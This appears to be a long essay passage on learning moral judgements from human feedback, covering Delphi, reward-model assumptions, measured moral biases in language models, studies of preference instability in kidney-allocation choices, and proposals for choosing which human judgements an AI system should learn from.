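Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to its website also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the site added a disclaimer.

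Jiang and colleagues trace their method to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later argued that people should also test such judgements against principles, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge Delphi does not do. Norm Bank also falls short of the conditions Rawls set for considered judgements, because its labels don't show whether a crowdworker was well informed or had thought about the case.

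The researchers tried two remedies, one similar to override in people and the other to education. The first system collects Delphi's verdicts on an act, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill", and searches for the answer that best reconciles them. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on deliberately provocative questions and lowered it by 2.0% on Norm Bank. The system does not change Delphi's own verdicts, but the rules can override them, much as Ruth's argument can override her appetite.

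For the other remedy, annotators checked Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the public, and the researchers trained a new version on the corrections. They then asked both versions whether each of 213 groups of people has each of 38 human rights. The original denied the right in 1.3% of cases and the new version in 0.7%. This time the system's immediate answers changed, but people had found and corrected the mistakes.

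Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that greater accuracy would not solve the basic problem. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can come close because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral verdicts can't be checked this way, and where most people are prejudiced against Roma, the average verdict would be prejudiced too. At best, a system like Delphi matches what a poll of the same population would have found then. Talat and colleagues think ethics develops through debate and dissent, as it did when people came to condemn slavery, and that averaging existing opinions can't replace this.

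Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to prescribe a moral truth. Talat and colleagues answer that telling someone an act is wrong is already prescribing. Most users would probably take such an answer as a prescription. Talat and colleagues' comparison with the ox is more disputable, since some philosophers think moral questions do have correct answers. But the worry about averages applies either way, because a majority can be wrong even when a question has a correct answer.

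### From comparisons to scores

To train chatbots, engineers often ask people which of two answers is better. The record usually contains the question, the two answers and the choice, but not how quickly the rater decided or whether she changed her mind. Engineers then train a reward model to generally give higher scores to the answers people chose.

This requires an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality. It treats people as usually choosing the option they value more, but sometimes slipping, and slipping more often when the options are close in value. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the probability that someone prefers A is

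e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The predicted share of people who choose A depends only on the gap between the scores. It is half when the gap is zero and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Conversely, if a share p of people prefer A, the gap that fits their choices is ln(p/(1 − p)). Hendrycks and colleagues used the same formula to learn how pleasant situations are.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed steak. Answer A says it is fine and answer B says it is wrong. Raters compare the two answers, spend a week reading and talking about farming, and then compare the answers again.

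| Comparisons used | Share preferring A | Score gap (rA − rB) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 70% | +0.85 |
| After reflection | 40% | −0.41 |
| Both, in equal parts | 55% | +0.20 |

The pooled data show a weak preference for A. The group clearly favoured A at first but later leaned towards B, so the pooled score does not match the group's preference at either time.

Further training can then turn this weak preference into a strong one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) sets out the standard result that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the original chance of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the chances so that they add up to 100%. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often, a score gap of +0.20 would make it give A 55% of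 the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 10, and 98% with β at 20, even though most of the raters rejected A on reflection.

The formula is only partly to blame, since engineers could fit it separately to the comparisons made before and after reflection. They would then have to choose between two sets of scores. But when they pool the data, the formula treats the 45% of choices that favoured B as mistakes by a chooser with fixed values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's departures from this model are often systematic, as when the wording of a question sways them. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so it is unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change. On this view, the shift from 70% to 40% could be the most informative part of the data.

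Some experiments use people's scores even more directly. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, had people rate the morality of short descriptions of actions. A program then repeatedly chose among ten actions and received a reward close to the rating of the one it chose. The researchers counted an action as bad if its rating was below 50. Because they used the ratings both to train the program and to test it, a program that perfectly learned a prejudice shared by the raters would have received the highest possible score.

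Outsiders cannot easily tell how much human labels still influence the leading models in 2026. Dierking and colleagues include learning from human preferences among the widely used methods, but note that developers typically combine many objectives. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish principles for their models, and in 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model, instead of a human rater, uses such principles to compare answers. People's intuitions may still affect the process, because the grading model learned from human writing and perhaps from human comparisons.

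### Do models share people's moral biases?

Systems that learn from quick judgements might also learn the errors in them. One possible error is omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with a range of language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the first study, in which the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did when the benefits of an act conflicted with a moral rule.

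Most of the models also tended to answer "no", however the researchers phrased the question. Suppose a man finds out that a colleague has been inflating her expenses. Such a model is inclined to say no whether he asks if he should report her or if he should keep quiet, so the advice he gets depends on how he words the question. People did not show this yes–no bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in a further study with more natural dilemmas, the models showed both biases and people showed neither.

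The models therefore can't simply have copied these biases from how people judge dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably caused the biases. This may be because raters like cautious answers, and both "no" and "don't get involved" sound cautious. In that case, the biases would come from how people judge advice, even though the same people would not show them when facing the dilemma themselves. The models in the study have since been replaced, so newer ones may behave differently.

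Other comparisons also found models with more extreme versions of human preferences. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked models whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Like people, the models mostly favoured saving more lives and saving humans over pets, but they tended to be more uncompromising than people. This would be expected if training turns a small gap in scores into a strong preference, but the study did not test that explanation.

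Such results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a study from January 2026, gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the same questions as people and also checked for effects of order and labels.

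Some more recent work does find shared biases. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report that people and language models are both biased towards blaming driverless cars. *A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026, found that the framing of a scenario could move models' reasoning away from utilitarian standards much as it does people's, perhaps more so in GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was already several years old by then. Also, someone who rejects utilitarianism need not count the departure as an error.

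A resemblance to human bias can also be superficial. One model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained scored "my cup is half full" well above "my cup is half empty", which looks like a human framing effect. But it also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, which hardly anyone would agree with. Removing every human bias would not be enough to make a model a good judge either, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

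### Copying a verdict and being able to revise it

A system might be said to have inherited people's moral intuitions if it copies their verdicts, copies the pattern of their biases, or has acquired their capacity to revise their judgements. Delphi is good evidence that systems can copy verdicts. The evidence that they copy biases is mixed, since some of the models' biases resemble people's and others seem to come from training. Neither kind of evidence shows that a system can revise its judgements. Delphi could have matched every label in Norm Bank and kept repeating those labels after the crowdworkers had changed their minds.

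A defender of these systems could reply that language models learn from much more than labels. The models first train on enormous amounts of text, in which people argue, apologise and explain why they changed their beliefs. ETHICS kept only the votes from a Reddit discussion, but a language model may have trained on the whole discussion, including any comment that changed someone's mind.

Delphi offers slight support for this. When Jiang and colleagues asked it whether groups "should have" various human rights, instead of whether they "have" them, its error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They take this as a sign that the system had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But the two questions also differ in meaning. Someone describing the situation in North Korea could deny that people there have a certain right while firmly believing that they should have it.

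Text about changes of mind could teach a model which arguments persuade people, but an experiment by Dierking and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the model's own verdicts would come to depend on those arguments. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose that side almost every time. As training went on, they became worse at choosing the other side's answer when told to, and at recognising which answer it was. For a while, some could still argue for the other side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answers. So a model's ability to produce an argument doesn't guarantee that the argument can affect its choices.

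This training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not show how ordinary chatbots behave. The models also regained much of their lost ability to follow the other side when the researchers trained them only to recognise which answer expressed which view, though their usual preference stayed mostly the same.

A chatbot that changes its verdict during a conversation isn't strong evidence of revision. Oh and Demberg got models to change their answers by relabelling the options, which gave the models no reason to change them. Even if a user's argument changes the verdict, it normally leaves the model's underlying numbers as they were, so the next person to ask will probably get the old answer.

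A model would come closer to having an educated intuition if it trained on the reasons against factory-farmed beef and then, without reasoning step by step, objected to eggs from caged hens and accepted lab-grown steak. But the researchers would have chosen the reasons and decided that the old answers needed correcting, as the annotators did for Delphi. Ruth, by contrast, could begin to doubt her reaction after dinner without anyone telling her to.

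## Telling moral change from noise in human feedback

Most datasets of moral judgements can't show whether someone has changed her mind or merely wavered, because each person answers each question only once. Since 2024, researchers at Duke University, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have asked the same people to make the same moral choices on several days. Participants changed a noticeable share of their answers, but it is much harder to tell why they did.

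### Ten sessions of the same choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants saw how many years of life each patient would gain, how many elderly dependents they had, how long they had waited, how many hours a week they could work afterwards, and whether they were under- or overweight. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions. The smaller study, which described patients more simply, had 19 participants.

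Three of the six repeated comparisons were easy, and people almost never changed their answers to them. The other three were hard. In one, patient A would gain 10 years, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their usual choice. On the hard comparisons it averaged 86% to 88%, so about one answer in eight went against the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six comparisons. Moral judgements also vary on questions that don't involve kidneys. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8% to 20% of people reversed their verdicts on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

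The stability score is easy to misread. Someone who chooses A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, but two of her ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. The score also ignores the order of the answers. A person who chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five scores 50%, as does a person who alternates between them. The first has probably changed her mind, while the second seems undecided.

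Haste does not seem to explain the instability, because on the hard comparisons people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair described above, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Few of them were misclicks, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

People changed their answers most when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score each patient. On the hard comparisons, the closer the two scores were, the less stable the answers tended to be (a correlation of about 0.5). A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose one patient one day and the other the next without any change in her values. A system trained on one day's answers would treat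 her choice as a real preference. Engineers can't just drop the close cases, because those cases give the most information about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people, which agreed about 73% of the time. But even when the researchers simulated a person who always followed one fixed rule, models of her sessions agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to pin down even a simple rule.

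Boerstler and colleagues took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from one session to the next. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person with a fixed rule would sometimes make mistakes, and those mistakes would also make the models disagree.

### A larger study, and predictions that got worse

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design with more people, analysing 404 participants who had completed at least three of five sessions. The sessions were about two days apart on average. The patients now had eight features, including their past drinking, their violent crimes and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. Response instability averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison. It was lowest where nearly every feature favoured the same patient and much higher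 where the features conflicted. People who took more features into account also answered less consistently.

To find out whether people had changed how they decide, the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). The paper also divides participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to them. It puts 153 people in the less stable half on both measures and 147 in the more stable half on both. These counts do not establish how many people changed, because a median split would class half of the participants as unstable on each measure however little anyone had changed.

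The 153 least stable people seemed to keep revising the weight they gave to different features. However, the researchers measured this by adding up the changes from each session to the next. That total can never fall, so it would rise even for someone whose weights varied randomly around the same values.

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on part of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Either random slips or real changes of mind could explain the difference.

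They then trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. If people's values are fixed and they slip at a constant rate, the network should make many mistakes, but no more in the fifth session than in the second. For the least stable group, mistakes became more frequent over time in three of the four tests, each of which used a different session for training. This is the study's best evidence that these people's answers reflected more than constant noise.

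The increase was only a few percentage points, though, and boredom could also explain it. Someone who has lost interest by the fourth session will make more mistakes, which makes her harder to predict even if her values haven't changed. One way to check would be to train a network on a late session and test it on earlier ones. If people's values had drifted, the network should be less accurate the earlier the session, whereas if they had only become careless, it should predict their early answers at least as well as their late ones.

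### What a third session can separate

The order of a person's answers can help distinguish slips from lasting changes. Suppose 1,000 people choose between two patients, and 150 of them answer differently on a second day.

Perhaps everyone has a settled view but occasionally gives the other answer by mistake. If the chance of a slip in each session is e, a person's two answers differ when she slips in exactly one session, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). This is 15% when e is about 8%. Or perhaps nobody slips, and 150 people have changed their minds for good. Both explanations fit the data from two sessions equally well.

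A third session can help distinguish slips from lasting changes of mind among the 150 people who switched answers between the first two. If every switch came from a slip, half of them slipped in the first session and half in the second. Those who slipped in the first will mostly repeat their second answer, and those who slipped in the second will mostly return to their first. A few people in each group will slip in the third session, but these slips cancel out, so 75 people should return to their first answer. If all 150 had changed their minds for good, nobody should return.

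The switches may include both slips and lasting changes. On these assumptions, the share of all participants who switch and then return is e(1 − e), where e is the chance of a slip, regardless of how many others have changed their minds. If 45 of the 1,000 switch and then return, e is about 4.7%. Slips at that rate are too rare to explain all 150 switches, but lasting changes in about 7.3% of people would account for the rest.

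| Explanation | Different answer on day two | Back to the first answer on day three |
|---|---|---|
| Slips of about 8% per session, no lasting change | 150 | 75 |
| Lasting change in 15% of people, no slips | 150 | 0 |
| Slips of 4.7% per session, lasting change in 7.3% of people | 150 | 45 |

If every switch is a slip, half of the people who switch should return to their earlier answer, even if some people answer at random and others never slip. This holds only if each person's chance of slipping stays the same across sessions and one slip doesn't make another more likely. Someone who remembers a careless answer and repeats it will seem to have changed her mind. A sincere change of mind that is later reversed will look like a slip. Leaving more time between sessions would make people less likely to remember their answers, but could also make them more likely to change their minds and then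 change back.

Even a clear, lasting change may not be an improvement. In the first session, three participants might all choose a patient who used to drink heavily over one who never drank, then reverse that choice in the next two sessions. One has decided, after thinking about it, that people should answer for their past choices. Another is tired of reading eight features and now looks only at the drinking. The third has started to resent drinkers because her new flatmate comes home drunk and wakes her up. Their answers are identical, and further sessions might show only that all three changes had lasted.

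Stable judgements can still be bad. A person who despises fat people and always passes over the obese patient would score 100% for stability. The studies also can't distinguish forming a new intuition from overriding an old one, because they did not combine a strict deadline with the other signs of a changed intuition.

### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral views, such as those from reflection or experience, and ignore arbitrary ones, which come from tiredness, inattention or bias. The aim is sensible, but they concede that they usually can't distinguish the two with their data.

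The people with more stable answers came to rely increasingly on a few features. A participant might start by weighing five things and end up considering mainly how many years each patient would gain. She may have worked out what matters most to her, as people often do when they face a new kind of choice, or she may have found a shortcut because she was tired. The researchers would want a system to follow her later answers in the first case and perhaps her earlier ones in the second, but she would make the same choices in both.

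Engineers already have methods for handling both moral change and noise, but they have to know which one they are dealing with. Some methods give more weight to a person's latest answers, which will be her most careless ones if she is tired. Others treat unusual answers as probable mistakes, and may discard a new view she has reached through reflection.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated three kinds of instability in people's moral judgements. With response noise, a person's values are fixed but she answers close questions inconsistently. With preference noise, the values themselves vary around an average. In the third kind, her values change partway through. The researchers tested active learning, in which a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative question to ask next. It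 coped well with response noise and with small amounts of preference noise. But when a simulated person's values changed drastically and there were many features to consider, it did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes did worse, because it still relied on her old answers.

An obvious remedy is to ask people for their reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Two of the comparisons between patients came from the hard set that Boerstler's participants had answered inconsistently. While explaining their views, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. Two reconsidered whether dependents should count. Another said that a patient's working hours were irrelevant, but then began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's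 life would be after the transplant, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

This last person might seem inconsistent to someone who saw only his choices. He explained that he had noticed a connection between working hours and something he already cared about, which makes the change look reasonable. The change is also a small example of ex post education, although the interview doesn't show whether he would react differently to the next such case.

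The interviews also suggest that missing information may make answers unstable, even when people are careful and their values stay the same. Six people were unsure of some of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. One participant imagined that ten more years of life would mean a patient left behind a young adult rather than a child. The description didn't give the child's age, so she might have answered differently if she had pictured a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Thursday, while still caring about the same things.

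However, explanations are not always reliable, because people confabulate. An interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may also prompt someone to give a new one that soon loses its appeal, and the interviewers did not follow up with participants to see whether the changes lasted. Interviews with twenty people can show that such changes happen, but not how often they explain the instability in the larger studies.

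### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

More data would help with many of these problems, but behaviour can reveal only so much, however much of it we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into actions, and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

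Even if an observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, every possible reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, the process that turns her values into actions. Suppose a participant always gives a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life. She may choose this way because she values years of life. She may also value nothing and follow a fixed routine. She may value each of her actions for its own sake, so that by definition she never makes a mistake. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and always choose the action that serves her wants worst.

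Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account that fits the evidence, does not rule out the stranger explanations here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. "She values exactly what she does" needs little more, because a program can describe her behaviour and add one short instruction. A realistic account also has to specify what she values apart from her behaviour, and how strongly tiredness or the order of the questions distorts her choices.

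We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse all her values and replace her planner with one that pursues the opposite of the values it is given, her behaviour stays the same, and the program describing her hardly gets longer.

The result assumes that the program is written in a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as picking the highest-valued action or reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account is more complex than the strange ones. A proof would need a formal definition of "realistic", and they think finding one would probably already solve the problem.

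Nobody seriously believes that people who choose between kidney patients are trying to pick the wrong one. We may still be able to know what others value, but the result implies that we must rely on more than their behaviour and a preference for simplicity. We also need what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. The usual formula for learning from comparisons includes one, since it treats people's departures from their values as random. The three-session calculation also relied on the assumption that one slip does not make another more likely.

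Asking people to explain themselves still requires assumptions, because what they say is also behaviour that we have to interpret. The man who changed his mind about working hours gave a reason, but we can learn about his values from it only if we assume he was sincere and knew why he had changed his mind.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions about human psychology, together with plenty of data, will let us infer the rest. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and that these judgements often agree. Researchers have also had some success with specific biases. For example, Owain Evans and colleagues modelled the human tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred people's preferences and the strength of this bias together.

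In the kidney studies, we could assume that people usually try to choose the patient they think has the better claim, and that it doesn't matter which side of the screen a patient appears on. The first assumption rules out a participant who always chooses the patient she thinks has the weaker claim. The second lets us identify some errors, because a participant who changes her answer whenever the patients swap sides is making a mistake by almost anyone's standards, including her own.

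Such assumptions are less helpful when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Psychologists might find that a participant judges drinkers more harshly when she is tired. If we call her tired answers errors, we also assume that her rested answers are a better guide to her values. That is plausible, and Rawls would have agreed, but it is a claim about which judgements should count rather than a further fact about her behaviour. The woman with the noisy flatmate is a harder case. A researcher could establish that her answers changed in the week he moved in, but would still have to decide whether living with a drinker had biased her or taught her something.

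## Which judgements should a system learn from?

Developers have to choose which moral judgements a system should learn from, because data about people's behaviour can't determine which judgements should count. A system could learn from people's first reactions, or from the judgements they give after teaching or time to think. It could also try to predict what people would conclude after ideal reflection, or follow written principles that people have revised against particular cases. All four approaches would probably lead a system to condemn kicking a dog, but they could easily lead to different verdicts on eating a factory-farmed steak.

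### First reactions

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that websites collect first reactions, such as clicks, likes and short comments, almost for free, while a judgement that takes five hours of checking is too expensive to gather by the million.

First reactions may also contain knowledge that people can't put into words, like the sense Railton's lawyer had that she was losing the jury. Psychologists have identified many principles that influence moral judgements, but according to Griffiths and his co-authors (2019), these findings often don't hold in realistic cases where the principles conflict. They trained a powerful model on the Moral Machine dataset, a large collection of people's verdicts on whom a driverless car should spare, and used it to improve a simpler model that people can interpret. If this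 works, people's verdicts contain patterns that psychologists had not yet described.

Such a pattern could also be a prejudice. The crash dilemmas vary the victims' fitness and social status, so a model that captured everyone's unspoken priorities might learn to sacrifice people who are fat or poor first. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that first reactions deserve most trust where people get prompt feedback. A developer could reasonably rely on them to judge whether an apology sounds sincere, but has less reason to rely on them to weigh a cow's suffering against a meal.

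### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Considered judgements should suffer less from haste and ignorance. They also suit the aim of Keswani and colleagues, who want a system to follow changes of mind that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. Considered judgements take longer to collect, so Evans and colleagues tested whether a program could predict people's slow judgements from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

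Their volunteers estimated the probability that a claim was true, then had two chances to revise the estimate. Some claims were about quantities, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and volunteers could not look anything up. Others were statements by American politicians, and volunteers could search online. For quantities, they had 15 seconds, then another minute, then another three minutes. For political statements, the three periods were 30 seconds, a minute and a half, and six minutes. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements.

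The researchers then hid most of the slow judgements from their learning programs during training. The table shows the lowest error any program achieved, measured as the average squared difference between predicted and actual slow judgements.

| Slow judgements left in the training data | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 10% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 3% | 0.112 | 0.127 |
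| None (always guess 50%) | 0.138 | 0.137 |

With only 3% of the slow judgements, the best programs kept about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing. But Evans and colleagues warn that the dataset is a poor test, because the volunteers' slow answers were not very different from their quick ones. One of the most accurate programs also used other people's answers to the same question, without using the question's wording or the volunteer's identity, so it could not have predicted answers to a question that nobody had answered.

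Slow answers about whales were more accurate on average, but there is no answer key to show whether the same is true of moral questions, such as those about steak. Developers also need slow judgements most on the questions where reflection changes people's minds, and they may not know in advance which those are.

Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford researchers, had a larger aim. Its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* compares the project to the first step of "distillation", which means training a fast system to predict the judgements people reach with more and more help. Such a system would resemble an educated intuition in one respect, because it would quickly produce answers that people once had to work out slowly.

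### Reflection guided by a chatbot

Another approach is to help people reflect while they give their judgements. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system that asks people what they mean by a value such as respect. Their 21 participants watched short clips of a blue figure moving around a grid of four orchards. The figure could pick apples or collect rubbish, in its own orchard or in someone else's.

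The system first chose a few contrasting clips, and the participant explained in a sentence or two whether the blue figure was acting respectfully. A language model then guessed which features the participant had relied on, such as whether the figure stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider, such as whether it helped with the rubbish. The participant responded to both and could explain the first clips again. Next, the system presented a clip that it could not classify confidently for the participant to judge. Finally, the language model used the whole conversation to predict the participant's verdicts on new clips.

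These predictions were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. Guessing would score 50%, because the scoring weights both verdicts equally. A model trained on everyone's labels together scored only 48%, apparently because people disagreed so much about respect. In a second study, nine people judged driverless car dilemmas, and the scores were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. People agreed more about these dilemmas, and a simple model trained on their pooled labels scored 77%, so the dialogue can't replace ordinary labels where people largely agree.

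Participants labelled the test clips after the dialogue, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate model of their views. Several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. If someone began to care about rubbish because the system mentioned it, that system had a record of the conversation and the simpler system did not. The dialogue might therefore have made people's verdicts easier to predict partly by changing them.

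*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a later paper about the same 30 participants, argues that people construct their preferences when they face something new, so a system should help them do it. This seems right for robots in orchards, since few people arrive with a settled opinion about them. The argument is less reassuring for abortion, where a suggestion could shift a view someone already holds.

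### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked people about abortion. They object to averaging people's values because people learn over their lives, and an average would discard what some have learned. Their method tries to identify which values people see as an improvement on others.

They recruited 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 might ask about a time when they had lived by the value behind it, and what they had paid attention to then. It used the answers to write a short card describing the value,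 which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these stories and voted on whether the person had become wiser. The researchers call value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B or balances B with something else that matters.

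Where a majority agreed that one value was wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two, producing a map of 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages, which gives a value more credit for beating values that have beaten others. The value that women who had considered an abortion gave most often, which the researchers called "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top as more votes came in, but ranked slightly lower when the researchers simply counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though a single value is weak evidence.

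About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the map. But the votes depended on stories that the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to write as plausible gains in wisdom, and a good story can make almost any change in values look like growth. A writer could describe Ruth learning to think about the animal her meal came from, or learning to put a friend's kindness before her scruples. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that participants may be open to this kind of influence. They could test for it by having the model write each story in both directions and checking whether people still favour the same value.

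### What people would conclude after ideal reflection

Considered judgements can still be badly wrong, since a week of reading will not rid someone of every error common in her time. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a more ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition. Under his definition, which Klingefjord and colleagues quote, an AI system would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those predicted wishes agree.

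The attraction of training a system to predict what better-informed people would judge is that it would not be stuck with its builders' moral mistakes. In a society that kept slaves, a system trained on considered judgements would probably have defended slavery, but one that made this prediction correctly might have opposed it.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that ideal reflection has a single result. His best guess had roughly been that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, but he came to think that this view can't supply an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out.

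Suppose Ruth has a thousand years to think and a perfect memory. If she begins with Rachels's article and a visit to a slaughterhouse, she might end up appalled by all farming, but if she begins with ten years on a small, careful farm, she might conclude that a good life followed by a painless death does an animal no wrong. By the end, both versions of Ruth know the same facts, and neither has made an obvious mistake. We have a little evidence that this could happen, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw moral cases affected the principles they accepted afterwards.

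To rule out one of these routes as improper reflection, we need a standard for proper reflection. If the standard is whatever ideal Ruth would approve of, we must already know which Ruth is the ideal one. *On the limits of idealized values* lists this kind of circularity alongside the problem of multiple endpoints. Carlsmith also objects that the view makes people too passive. He thinks they can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become, and have to create themselves, often in the here and now.

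Yudkowsky's definition answers part of the objection, because the system is supposed to act only where the extrapolated wishes converge. For example, both versions of Ruth would presumably still condemn kicking a dog for fun. The restriction makes the proposal safer but less useful, because it may give no guidance on the questions that people find hard. Another possible reply is that "what we would conclude on ideal reflection" is just a placeholder until we understand morality better, which may be fine for philosophers but gives developers nothing to train a system on.

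Carlsmith himself responds that people may choose how much authority to give to different processes and imagined advisers. I find this the most convincing way to save the idea. But if people have to choose which kind of reflection to trust, the system depends on judgements they make now, without the benefit of ideal reflection.

Klingefjord and colleagues add the practical objection that it is unclear how a system would carry out the extrapolation, and that people could not easily check the result. If the system predicted that a wiser Ruth would give up meat, Ruth would have to trust the prediction.

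*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a more modest standard based on the person's actual later views. It scores a whole course of events by how far she supports it, given her preferences at some later time T. Ruth could at least say whether she was glad of a year of advice about food. The proposal leaves open how to measure her support, and the result depends on the choice of T, since she might be grateful after one year and resentful after five.

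### Written principles

Rawls described a way of finding principles that doesn't require anyone to predict the outcome of ideal reflection. A person starts with considered judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises whichever seems less secure, and carries on until her principles and judgements fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

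Ruth might begin with the principle that nobody should make an animal suffer. This would forbid vaccinating a cat, so she adds an exception for suffering that serves a serious need. The amended principle still rules out factory-farmed steak, which she had thought was fine. This time she finds the principle more convincing than her judgement, so she gives up the judgement. She treats her intuitions as evidence throughout, but a conflict with a single intuition is not enough by itself to make her reject a principle.

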